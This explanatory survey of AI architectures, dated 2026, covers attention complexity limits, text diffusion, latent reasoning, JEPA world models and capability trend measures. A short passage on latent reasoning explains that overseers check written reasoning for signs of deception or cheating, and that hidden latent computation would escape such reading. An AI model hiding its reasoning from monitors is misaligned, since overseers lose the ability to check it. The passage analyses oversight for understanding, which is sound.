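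A single attention unit with small networks before and after it can solve the Orthogonal Vectors problem. For n documents, Alman and Yu choose its parameters so that a document sharing m keywords with the current one gets a weight of n^(−3m) before the softmax rescales the weights. The weight is therefore 1 if the two share no keywords and at most 1/n³ otherwise. If any pair has no keywords in common, some output is at least 1/(n + 1). If no such pair exists, every output is below 1/n^1.5. With 1,000 documents, these bounds are about 0.001 and 0.00003, and the last network can detect the difference.

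The assumptions behind this result came into doubt in October 2026. Alman and Yu stated their main theorems under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), but note that the results also follow from the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture. SETH concerns satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to N variables makes a logical formula true. Under SETH, no algorithm stays substantially faster than trying all 2^N assignments as the formula's clauses get longer.

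*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two related hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The first was that finding three numbers that sum to zero takes essentially n² steps, and the second was that finding all shortest paths in a network takes essentially n³. The new running times are n^1.9992 and n^2.9995. The method does not speed up the Orthogonal Vectors problem.

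Later that month, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that solves satisfiability, for any fixed clause length, in time

2^O(N · log log N / √log N)

The exponent grows more slowly than N, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) implies ETH, so SETH is false too.

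The new algorithms for formulas are not known to disprove the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, because the known reduction goes only from formulas to lists. A standard method turns a formula with N variables into an Orthogonal Vectors problem with about 2^(N/2) lists, so an n^1.9 algorithm for n lists would solve the formula in about 2^(0.95N) steps. But a faster algorithm for formulas does not give a faster way to search arbitrary lists. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, confirmed in November that the conjecture was still open despite the new algorithms.

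Alman and Yu's limit therefore still stands, but SETH, the conjecture it depends on, has lost its best-known supporting argument. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many other results based on ETH still hold, with slightly weaker bounds, under an older hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis can't replace SETH here because it allows satisfiability algorithms that run in 2^(0.95N) steps.

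Chukhin proved a version of the conjecture that needs no assumption, for circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates. The proof does not cover neural networks, because they can also add and average.

Similar limits apply to computing attention itself faster. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, present an algorithm that calculates attention to any chosen precision in time of about

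n^(2 − 2/(k + 1)), with k = ⌊d/2⌋

Here d is the number of entries in each key, and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. For keys with two or three entries, the time is close to proportional to n. For keys with 128 entries, the exponent is about 1.97. At a million tokens, that would be only 1.5 times faster than quadratic time, and overhead that the formula leaves out could easily exceed the speedup. If the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture holds, every algorithm needs nearly quadratic time once d grows with n.

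These results restrict models built entirely from fixed-size memories or short windows. Hybrids avoid these limits because their remaining attention layers take quadratic time, as does DeepSeek's indexer. The theorems also concern the hardest cases among very large inputs, and users may rarely need to compare every pair exactly. An agent that needs to do so can write a short program for it.

Transformers have theoretical weaknesses. Alman and Yu cite a problem that an ordinary algorithm solves in quadratic time but that a one-layer transformer can solve only if it is very large. Fichtl and colleagues say the latest version of RWKV, a recurrent model, can do things that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't. A recurrent layer updates its memory at every token, which suits tasks such as tracking objects through a long series of swaps.

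### Filling in text instead of continuing it

Text diffusion changes the order in which a model writes. LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters from 2025, starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fills them in over several passes. Its training hides a random share t of the tokens in a text and has the network predict them from the rest:

L(θ) = − average of (1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens; θ)

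The sum runs over the hidden tokens xᵢ, and θ stands for the network's parameters. Dividing by t keeps texts with many hidden tokens from dominating training.

Google showed an experimental model of this type, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025. DiffusionGemma, the 2026 model that writes in blocks of 256 tokens, is an open LLM that uses the same method. It needs eight blocks for a 2,000-token answer, so if each block took 20 passes, the network would run 160 times instead of 2,000. The total arithmetic may go up because each run handles a whole block, but a chip can process the positions in a block at the same time. This uses capacity that largely goes unused when a model writes one token at a time for a single user.

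The drawback is that the network chooses each token in a pass independently of the others. Suppose a sentence has two blanks for the name of a city, and New York and Los Angeles are equally likely. If the model fills both blanks in the same pass, it will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. It can avoid this by filling the blanks in separate passes, but each extra pass slows it down.

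Diffusion by itself does not reduce the computation needed for long texts. LLaDA and DiffusionGemma are both transformers, and their attention layers still compare tokens in pairs. A model that revises the whole answer in every pass must also recompute the answer's keys and values each time. Writing in blocks reduces this recomputation because the keys and values of finished blocks no longer change.

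### Reasoning without words

A reasoning model that works in text has to turn each intermediate result into a token before it can continue. A token from a vocabulary of 262,144 entries carries at most 18 bits, while the network's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. In latent reasoning, the model instead runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly and produces words only at the end. It can therefore work longer on a hard problem without more parameters. The repeated layers can be ordinary transformer layers, so latent reasoning does not require a new kind of network.

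Latent reasoning would, however, leave overseers with less to read. Developers now look for signs of deception or cheating in the steps a reasoning model writes before it answers. Those steps are an incomplete record of what the network computes, but a person or a monitoring program can read them. A latent reasoner produces only lists of numbers before it answers, and researchers would need reliable ways to translate those numbers before they could check them for the same signs.

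The company Pathway combines latent reasoning with a fixed-size memory. Its Dragon Hatchling design (BDH) uses a form of linear attention, and *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports that it performs at the level of a transformer. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, turned it into a system for the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. In this older relative of the ARC-AGI-3 games, a few pairs of colored grids demonstrate a rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. BDH-CQ works in two stages:

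Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S_K)

In the first stage, the network writes the demonstrations D₁ to D_K into the memory S one after another. In the second, it updates a workspace H a set number of times while reading from the finished memory. It then converts H into the answer. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout, and the evaluation puzzles were not in the training data.

With 150 million parameters, BDH-CQ solved 118 of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles (29.5%), with two attempts per puzzle. Engdahl and colleagues calculate that each puzzle cost $0.0007. OpenAI's small commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna scored 34.2% at its low reasoning setting and cost about 11 times as much after a price cut in July 2026. OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra has scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

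The cost comparison favors BDH-CQ because its figure covers only hardware rental, at $3 an hour, while Luna's is a retail price that may include a profit. Luna is also a general model, whereas BDH-CQ was trained on puzzles of this kind. Auditors from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the score, but they are co-authors of the paper and had no access to the model's parameters. Pathway keeps the exact update rules secret, and the system also transforms inputs and ranks candidate answers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the result comes from latent reasoning.

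In a further test, BDH-CQ learned a new set of color substitutions from a few demonstrations in each puzzle. It applied up to eight substitutions without a mistake in all 96 cases, so its fixed-size memory was large enough for short lists of exact facts. In another test, the system correctly extended lines over distances more than twice as long as any in the demonstrations.

Sorting was much harder. The system had to put bars in order of height after seeing demonstrations with two to four bars. It was almost always right with up to five bars, but it solved 29 of 36 cases with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a follow-up with eight bars, it solved none of 24 cases when all the demonstrations were short, and 13 when one demonstration had eight bars. So part of the trouble was applying a rule beyond the range of the examples, but even with a suitable example the system failed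 almost half the time. Engdahl and colleagues list language and mathematical reasoning among the next steps for the design.

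## Could models that predict the world replace models that predict text?

Researchers have tested world models, which predict how a situation will change, mainly on robot arms, video games and simulated mazes. In these tests, the models do well on short tasks but poorly on long or unfamiliar ones. There is little evidence yet that they can do the work people give to LLMs. LeCun predicted in late 2025 that world models would be the dominant AI architecture within three to five years, according to Tech Brew (2025).

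### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

LeCun proposed his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. An embedding, or encoding, is a list of numbers that represents an image or a piece of video inside a network. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a version that Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video. Training repeats these steps:

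1. A program cuts a video clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and removes some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the remaining blocks into encodings.
3. Another network, the predictor, receives these encodings and the positions of the missing blocks, and predicts the missing blocks' encodings.
4. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and produces the encodings that the predictor should have found.
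5. An algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference.

The loss is

L(θ, φ) = ‖ P_φ(Δ, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y)) ‖₁

Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the complete clip, and Δ marks the missing positions. E is the encoder, with parameters θ, and P is the predictor, with parameters φ. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over the missing blocks. The copy's parameters θ̄ and the operation sg help prevent a failure called collapse.

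Suppose a clip shows a ball flying past a tree on a windy day. A model can predict the ball's path but not the exact position of every leaf. A model that has to reproduce pixels is penalized for each misplaced leaf, while a JEPA can omit the leaves from its encodings without penalty.

JEPA changes what a model learns to predict, but a developer can keep the network design that LLMs use. Both networks in V-JEPA 2, for example, are transformers.

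### Preventing collapse

The loss has a trivial solution. If the encoder encodes every clip as (0, 0), the predictor can always output (0, 0), and the error is zero even though the encodings contain no information. LLMs don't have this problem because their targets come from real text, whereas a JEPA produces its own targets.

In V-JEPA 2, θ̄ is a slowly moving average of the encoder's recent parameters, and sg stops the algorithm from adjusting the targets directly to make them easier to predict. This works in practice, but Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, point out that the theory behind it is limited. Their own small model uses an explicit penalty instead:

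L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Here zₜ₊₁ is the encoding of the next video frame, and ẑₜ₊₁ is the model's prediction of it from the current frame and action. Z is a batch of encodings, and λ, normally 0.1, sets the penalty's strength. SIGReg, a method from *LeJEPA* (2025), projects the encodings onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the values along each direction differ from a standard bell curve. If every frame had the same encoding, the values along each direction would be identical, and the penalty would be large. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours.

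The bell curve also has a theoretical justification. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under certain conditions such training recovers the true variables behind a scene, such as an object's position. In their basic case, each variable z changes from one view to the next according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

Both z and the random noise η follow standard bell curves, and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the two views. An encoding that is a linear function of the true variables keeps the correlation ρ, while a quadratic component has a correlation of only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, an encoding that gets half its variance from a quadratic distortion has a correlation of 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.81 = 0.855. Training favors high correlation, so it removes the distortion. The best encodings are the true variables, at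 most rotated or mirrored.

Within the class of worlds that Klindt and colleagues consider, this guarantee holds only for variables that follow a bell curve, which real data often don't. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes their test with a simulated two-joint arm. The encodings recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95 when the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, but the R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an arm pursuing goals. This is a practical problem because most robot recordings show somebody pursuing a goal.

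### Planning with predicted outcomes

Internet video contains no motor commands, so V-JEPA 2 could not initially predict the effect of an action. Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a Franka robot arm. The recordings included failures and were not labelled by task or success. The new predictor takes the current encoding, the arm's position and an action, and outputs the next encoding.

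To control an arm, a program gives the model a photograph of the goal and searches for actions that lead there:

1. The encoder processes the current camera image and the goal photograph.
2. The program draws, say, 800 random sequences of actions.
3. The predictor computes the encoding that would result from each sequence.
4. The program scores each sequence by how far its result is from the goal:

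   score(a) = ‖ P(a; s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

Here a is the sequence, s is the arm's position, z is the current encoding and z_goal is the goal's encoding. Lower scores are better.
5. The program draws new sequences close to the best ones and scores them, repeating this for about ten rounds.
6. The arm carries out the first action of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

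The team tested this in two laboratories that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. For comparison, they also tested Octo, a vision-language-action model they had fine-tuned on the same collection of robot recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
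| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did well for a model with so little robot data and no training on these tasks. But people did part of the planning for the pick-and-place tasks by supplying three photographs, which showed the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the finished job. The table also can't show how V-JEPA 2 compares with newer models such as π0.5, because Octo dates from 2024.

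The team also had to try several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences of actions grows exponentially. With only ten options per step, there are 10¹⁸ possible 18-step plans.

### Longer plans and unfamiliar scenes

AMI Labs has published research on models that plan further ahead but has not said what products it intends to make. In September 2026 its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

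*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a paper with several authors from AMI Labs, stacks JEPAs in levels. Each level predicts in steps twice as long as those of the level below. The top level plans a rough route to the goal, and the states it predicts along the way become nearby goals for the next level down. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its destination in 18% of trials with one level and 73% with three, and the three-level version used less computation for planning. With four levels, success fell to 63%.

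The higher levels kept the robot's location but lost the position of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead. This makes their encodings better for measuring distance to a remote goal, but that alone helped little. When Zhang and colleagues used the three-level model's top encodings to score ordinary single-level plans, the plans succeeded 22% of the time. Another system, which planned at several time scales but used the same encodings for all of them, reached only a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate. Most of the gain in the maze therefore came from combining the higher-level encodings with planning at several time scales.

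The same paper applied the method to recordings of real robot arms in many different rooms. At first the encoder represented the room but not the arm, because an unchanging room is easy to predict. The plans were useless until the team added a loss that requires the model to infer the action from two successive encodings. Adding a second level improved the plans further. However, the test only compared the planned paths with those of human operators, and no robot carried out the planned paths.

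Hierarchical planning still takes a lot of computation. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports that a standard planner starts with 25 to 800 candidate sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. The paper replaces these rounds with a network that proposes plans in one pass. *FF-JEPA* (2026) addresses the need for a goal photograph by training another network to predict the next intermediate goal. Its results are preliminary and come from one simulated task.

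Changes in appearance cause more trouble. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) tested several world models on pushing a T-shaped block to a target. In one series of tests, LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8% of the time with the original colors, 12.0% when the pusher changed color and 6.0% when the background did. The team also found that prediction error was a poor guide to whether a plan would succeed.

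A hobby project shows a similar gap between prediction and planning. In *LeMario*, Bai (2026) trained a small JEPA on Super Mario Bros. The model predicted five steps ahead better than strong baselines and could steer Mario to nearby goals, but it could not reliably get him past the first major obstacle.

Planning can make a model's errors worse. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that a planner looks for whatever scores best inside the model, so it tends to find the model's mistakes. If a model wrongly predicts that an arm can pass through a table, a search over hundreds of candidate plans may well pick one that relies on this error.

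### Models that generate video

Generative world models predict the next image frame from the frames so far and an action, so people can watch the result or play in it. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames per second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, generates three-dimensional scenes instead of video, according to VentureBeat.

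Generating every picture takes a lot of computation if a robot has to compare many possible actions. Assran and colleagues fine-tuned NVIDIA's video model Cosmos on robot recordings and compared its planning with V-JEPA 2's on the same graphics processor. Cosmos took four minutes per action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. At those speeds, planning an 18-action pick-and-place run would take 72 minutes with Cosmos and about five with V-JEPA 2. Cosmos also failed every pick-and-place trial. Video generation doesn't have to be this slow, though, since DreamZero runs seven control steps a second.

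Video lets people inspect a prediction and compare it with what really happens. Some designs try to keep this advantage while making the prediction in encodings. PAN 2, an open model that an Abu Dhabi university released in November 2026, takes a scene and a written action, predicts how an internal representation will change, and converts that prediction into video, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026).

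### Agents that practice inside a model

Agents can also be trained inside a world model. In the Dreamer line of research, led by Danijar Hafner, a system first learns a world model from recorded experience. An agent then practices inside the model by reinforcement learning, using the rewards the model predicts. After training, the agent acts without searching through candidate actions, so it responds much faster than a planner. Fortune (2026) traces many of today's world models to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained agents this way.

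Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft from recordings of human players, without practicing in the game. Getting a diamond can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts.

### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human-written data will not take AI much beyond what people already know. They propose that agents learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results instead of human opinions of an answer. A health assistant, for example, could learn from its user's sleep and heart rate.

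This proposal concerns how a system learns, while JEPA concerns what it predicts, so developers can pursue either alone or combine them. As Transformer explains, an agent with a world model could test actions in simulation and would need less trial and error in reality, but so far this works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a mathematical system from Google DeepMind. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, and reinforcement learning then generated about 100 million more. But AlphaProof was built on a pretrained language model, and software could check every proof immediately. For a health assistant, feedback on whether advice worked might take months, and trying out bad advice to learn from the result would be unsafe. LLM developers already use reinforcement learning where checking is easy, but it is unclear how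 well it will work where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

### Learning after release

An agent that learns over months needs a way to retain what it learns. The fixed-size memories in hybrid models already do this within a single text. As the model reads, each correction Gated DeltaNet makes to its memory is in effect one step of gradient descent, the basic algorithm for training neural networks. But the memory normally starts empty for each new text, and the model's parameters don't change.

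In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT trained an LLM with 7 billion parameters to write its own training examples from a new passage, then fine-tuned it on those examples. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, without the passage in the prompt, rose from about 33% to 47%. When the model took in a series of passages, however, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. Core Automation hopes to avoid this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting. The experiment also used short passages rather than months of varied work. Updates after release would also make safety tests less informative, because the model in use would no longer be the one the developers tested.

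### Do LLMs already have world models?

Defenders of LLMs reply that predicting text can itself produce a model of the world. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, with no depiction of the board. A separate network could then determine the state of each square from the transformer's internal values. When the researchers changed those values to represent a different board position, the transformer's predicted moves changed to fit it.

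Accurate prediction doesn't always lead to such a model. Maes and colleagues cite research in which sequence models closely fitted the paths of physical systems but failed to recover the laws that produced them. For instance, a network can learn the shape of an orbit without learning how gravity would act on a new object.

An LLM can also use a world model outside its own network. GPT-6 Astra's prediction program for the ARC-AGI-3 maze game is one example, and other agents could call a physics simulator as a tool. JEPAs can also become parts of LLM systems. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combination achieved the best results among models with about 8 billion parameters on several video question-answering tests. World models could therefore become widespread without replacing LLMs.

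### What would count as beating an LLM

The block-pushing and maze experiments compare world models mostly with one another, so they can't show whether world models could replace LLMs. A more convincing test outside robotics could use long computer tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0. An agent built around a world model and an LLM agent would receive the same screenshots, the same tools and equal budgets for training and operation. The tasks would involve software that neither had trained on, and the LLM could write and run its own simulations.

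To replace a model that predicts text, a world model would have to complete clearly more tasks in full, not just have a lower prediction error. Its lead should also disappear when researchers switch off its predictions, because otherwise the lead might come from another part of the system.

A similar test would be possible in healthcare, one of AMI Labs' first target markets. Both systems could learn from the same patient records and then forecast how new patients' measurements will respond to treatment.

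However, if today's world models performed worse than language models, that would not prove LeCun wrong, because the world models are much smaller. V-JEPA 2's encoder, for example, has about a billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion.

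## What do measured trends say about which design will lead?

Measured trends show that the best AI systems are improving quickly, but most of these measurements can't show which design is responsible. Researchers learn more about network designs by training two of them at several sizes and comparing the results. The best-documented comparison suggests that the transformer's lead over older networks grew with scale, so small experiments may also underrate the next design.

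### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Skilled contractors first do most of the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

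p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, h is the horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model should complete half of 16-hour tasks and 80% of 4-hour tasks. For a 99% success rate, tasks could be no longer than about ten minutes.

GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in March, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The last two intervals overlap too much to show which model was better. Only five of the 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements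 above that length unreliable.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift all of them together and would not change the doubling time. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for the version that METR replaced in November.

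A steady doubling time does not mean that AI models master harder tasks at a steady rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while longer tasks get steadily harder. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

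*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful.

Agents also perform worse on real work than on tests. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. These rates imply a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, well below the 16 hours that METR had measured half a year earlier for a model from another company. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*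 that the gap between such internal data and the benchmark trends is growing.

The tasks behind METR's time horizon require an agent to use tools, so its rise shows that general LLMs are getting better at acting, at least in software. But METR tests each model in a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, and the result depends on both the model and the harness. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suspects that much of the recent gain came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses instead of larger models. METR's chart can't show whether he is right, because it gives one combined result per model.

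The measure also leaves out the work that suits multi-agent systems best. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so a team of agents that solves them all in an hour would not have a longer time horizon than one agent that solves a single problem.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of tests together, as hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In a common form of the method, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

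score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b were 0.15, a model 14 points above the difficulty would score 89%, and one 28 points above it would score 98.5%. Because the benchmarks share one scale, Epoch can compare models that were tested on different ones.

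The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch's November 11 brief. Epoch's trend line, fitted to data from before September, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174, so the new record was at the upper edge of the interval.

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the index would rise 28 points in two years. That gives 196 for November 2028 starting from the trend line, or 202 starting from the record. The assumed pace matters much more than the starting point. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year, and at that pace the record would rise to 186. At twice the recent pace, it would reach 230. Epoch would also need harder benchmarks to measure such scores, because once a model gets nearly everything right on the existing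 ones, they can't show how far its abilities exceed what they require.

The projection would be the same whether the 28 points came from a new network, better training or a better harness. The index depends little on the type of network, as three Chinese models released within a week of each other in February 2026 show.

| Model | Network | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | Attention to selected earlier tokens | 146.2 | 144.5 to 147.9 |
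| MiniMax M2.5 | Full attention in every layer | 146.8 | 140.2 to 147.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Mostly fixed-size memory, some attention | 147.2 | 145.1 to 148.2 |

A reader could not guess a model's network from its score in the table. However, the models also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't prove that the three networks are equally good.

A forecaster also could not have used the older trend to predict the newer one. If the trend for non-reasoning models had continued, the index would have been about 146 in November 2026, 28 points below the actual record. The index began rising more than twice as fast when reasoning models arrived. Developers kept the transformer for these models but changed how they trained it.

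OpenAI's data on pretraining support the same conclusion. The company published its models' log-perplexity, the average prediction error on text kept out of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that this error barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the index rose from 126 to 153. Mowshowitz therefore credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models, though pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the flat stretch may be a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text.

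Log-perplexity also cannot be used to compare every possible successor, because it applies only to models that predict text. V-JEPA 2 predicts encodings of video, so it has no such score.

### How scaling curves can cross

Developers can't afford to train every promising network at full size. They train small versions, fit a curve to the results and extrapolate. The usual curve is a power law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−a)

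L is the loss, or prediction error, and C is the computation used in training. E is the error that no amount of computation would remove, A sets the starting level, and the exponent a sets how fast the error falls as C grows.

Suppose a familiar network has A = 1.5 and a = 0.05, while a new one has A = 1.8 and a = 0.07. Both have E = 1.9, and C is measured in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

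| Operations in training | Loss, familiar network | Loss, new network |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.40 | 3.70 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.09 | 3.20 |
| 10²² | 2.85 | 2.84 |
| 10²⁴ | 2.65 | 2.58 |

A laboratory that stopped at 10²⁰ operations would choose the familiar network. The new network catches up at about 9 × 10²¹ operations, and at 10²⁴ the familiar one would need 6.6 times as much computation to match it. Researchers call this factor the compute-equivalent gain.

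The crossing point is very sensitive to the exponents. If the new network's exponent were 0.06 instead of 0.07, the curves would cross at about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 9,000 times as many. The extrapolation is useful only if the small experiments measure the exponents very precisely.

A lower loss also does not guarantee the abilities users want, as MiniMax found with linear attention. Comparisons of networks should therefore test recall and long reasoning at each size.

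### How much came from the transformer?

Before transformers, the leading language models were recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted power laws to the results. The transformers were better even at small sizes, and they improved faster with scale.

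| Scale of the comparison | Compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| Smaller models in the experiment | 7.9× |
| Larger models in the experiment | 29× |
| Typical training computation in 2017 | about 77× |
| Typical training computation in 2023 | 352× |

The last figure is a long extrapolation, from tiny models to a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, and is for an early transformer recipe. Gundlach and colleagues warn that it is sensitive to the LSTM's scaling exponent. They also found little research on how best to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years working this out for transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

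Other improvements to the network mattered much less. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with one that lacked several refinements introduced after 2017, and the two had almost the same exponent. Multiplying the gains of individual improvements over an LSTM predicted a total gain of 21.7×, but the combined system achieved only 7.9×. Adding up the expected benefits of several proposed successors may therefore overestimate their combined effect.

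The study accounts for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 72% of that gain came from the move to transformers. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated the transformer's advantage at about sevenfold, or 20% of the gains over nine years, also on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure of 60-fold from that research. Much of the disagreement may arise because the transformer's advantage grows with model size, so no single number can describe it.

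The choice of baseline causes a similar problem. Many recent transformers are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this technique gives a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. Measured against an LSTM, however, the efficiency of such models appears to grow by 63% a year as developers build larger ones, even without any new inventions. A fast rate of algorithmic progress therefore does not prove that new designs are arriving quickly.

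Recent estimates of that rate are high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because some improvements only show their value in large experiments, as Gundlach found.

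"Algorithmic progress" in these estimates can include better data, training methods and networks. The sixfold rate is good evidence that ideas matter as well as bigger computers, but it gives no reason to expect the next large gain to come from replacing attention. Gundlach and colleagues identify only one change between 2012 and 2023 to a network with a markedly steeper scaling curve, and one case is too few to estimate how often such changes occur.

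AI models may now be speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

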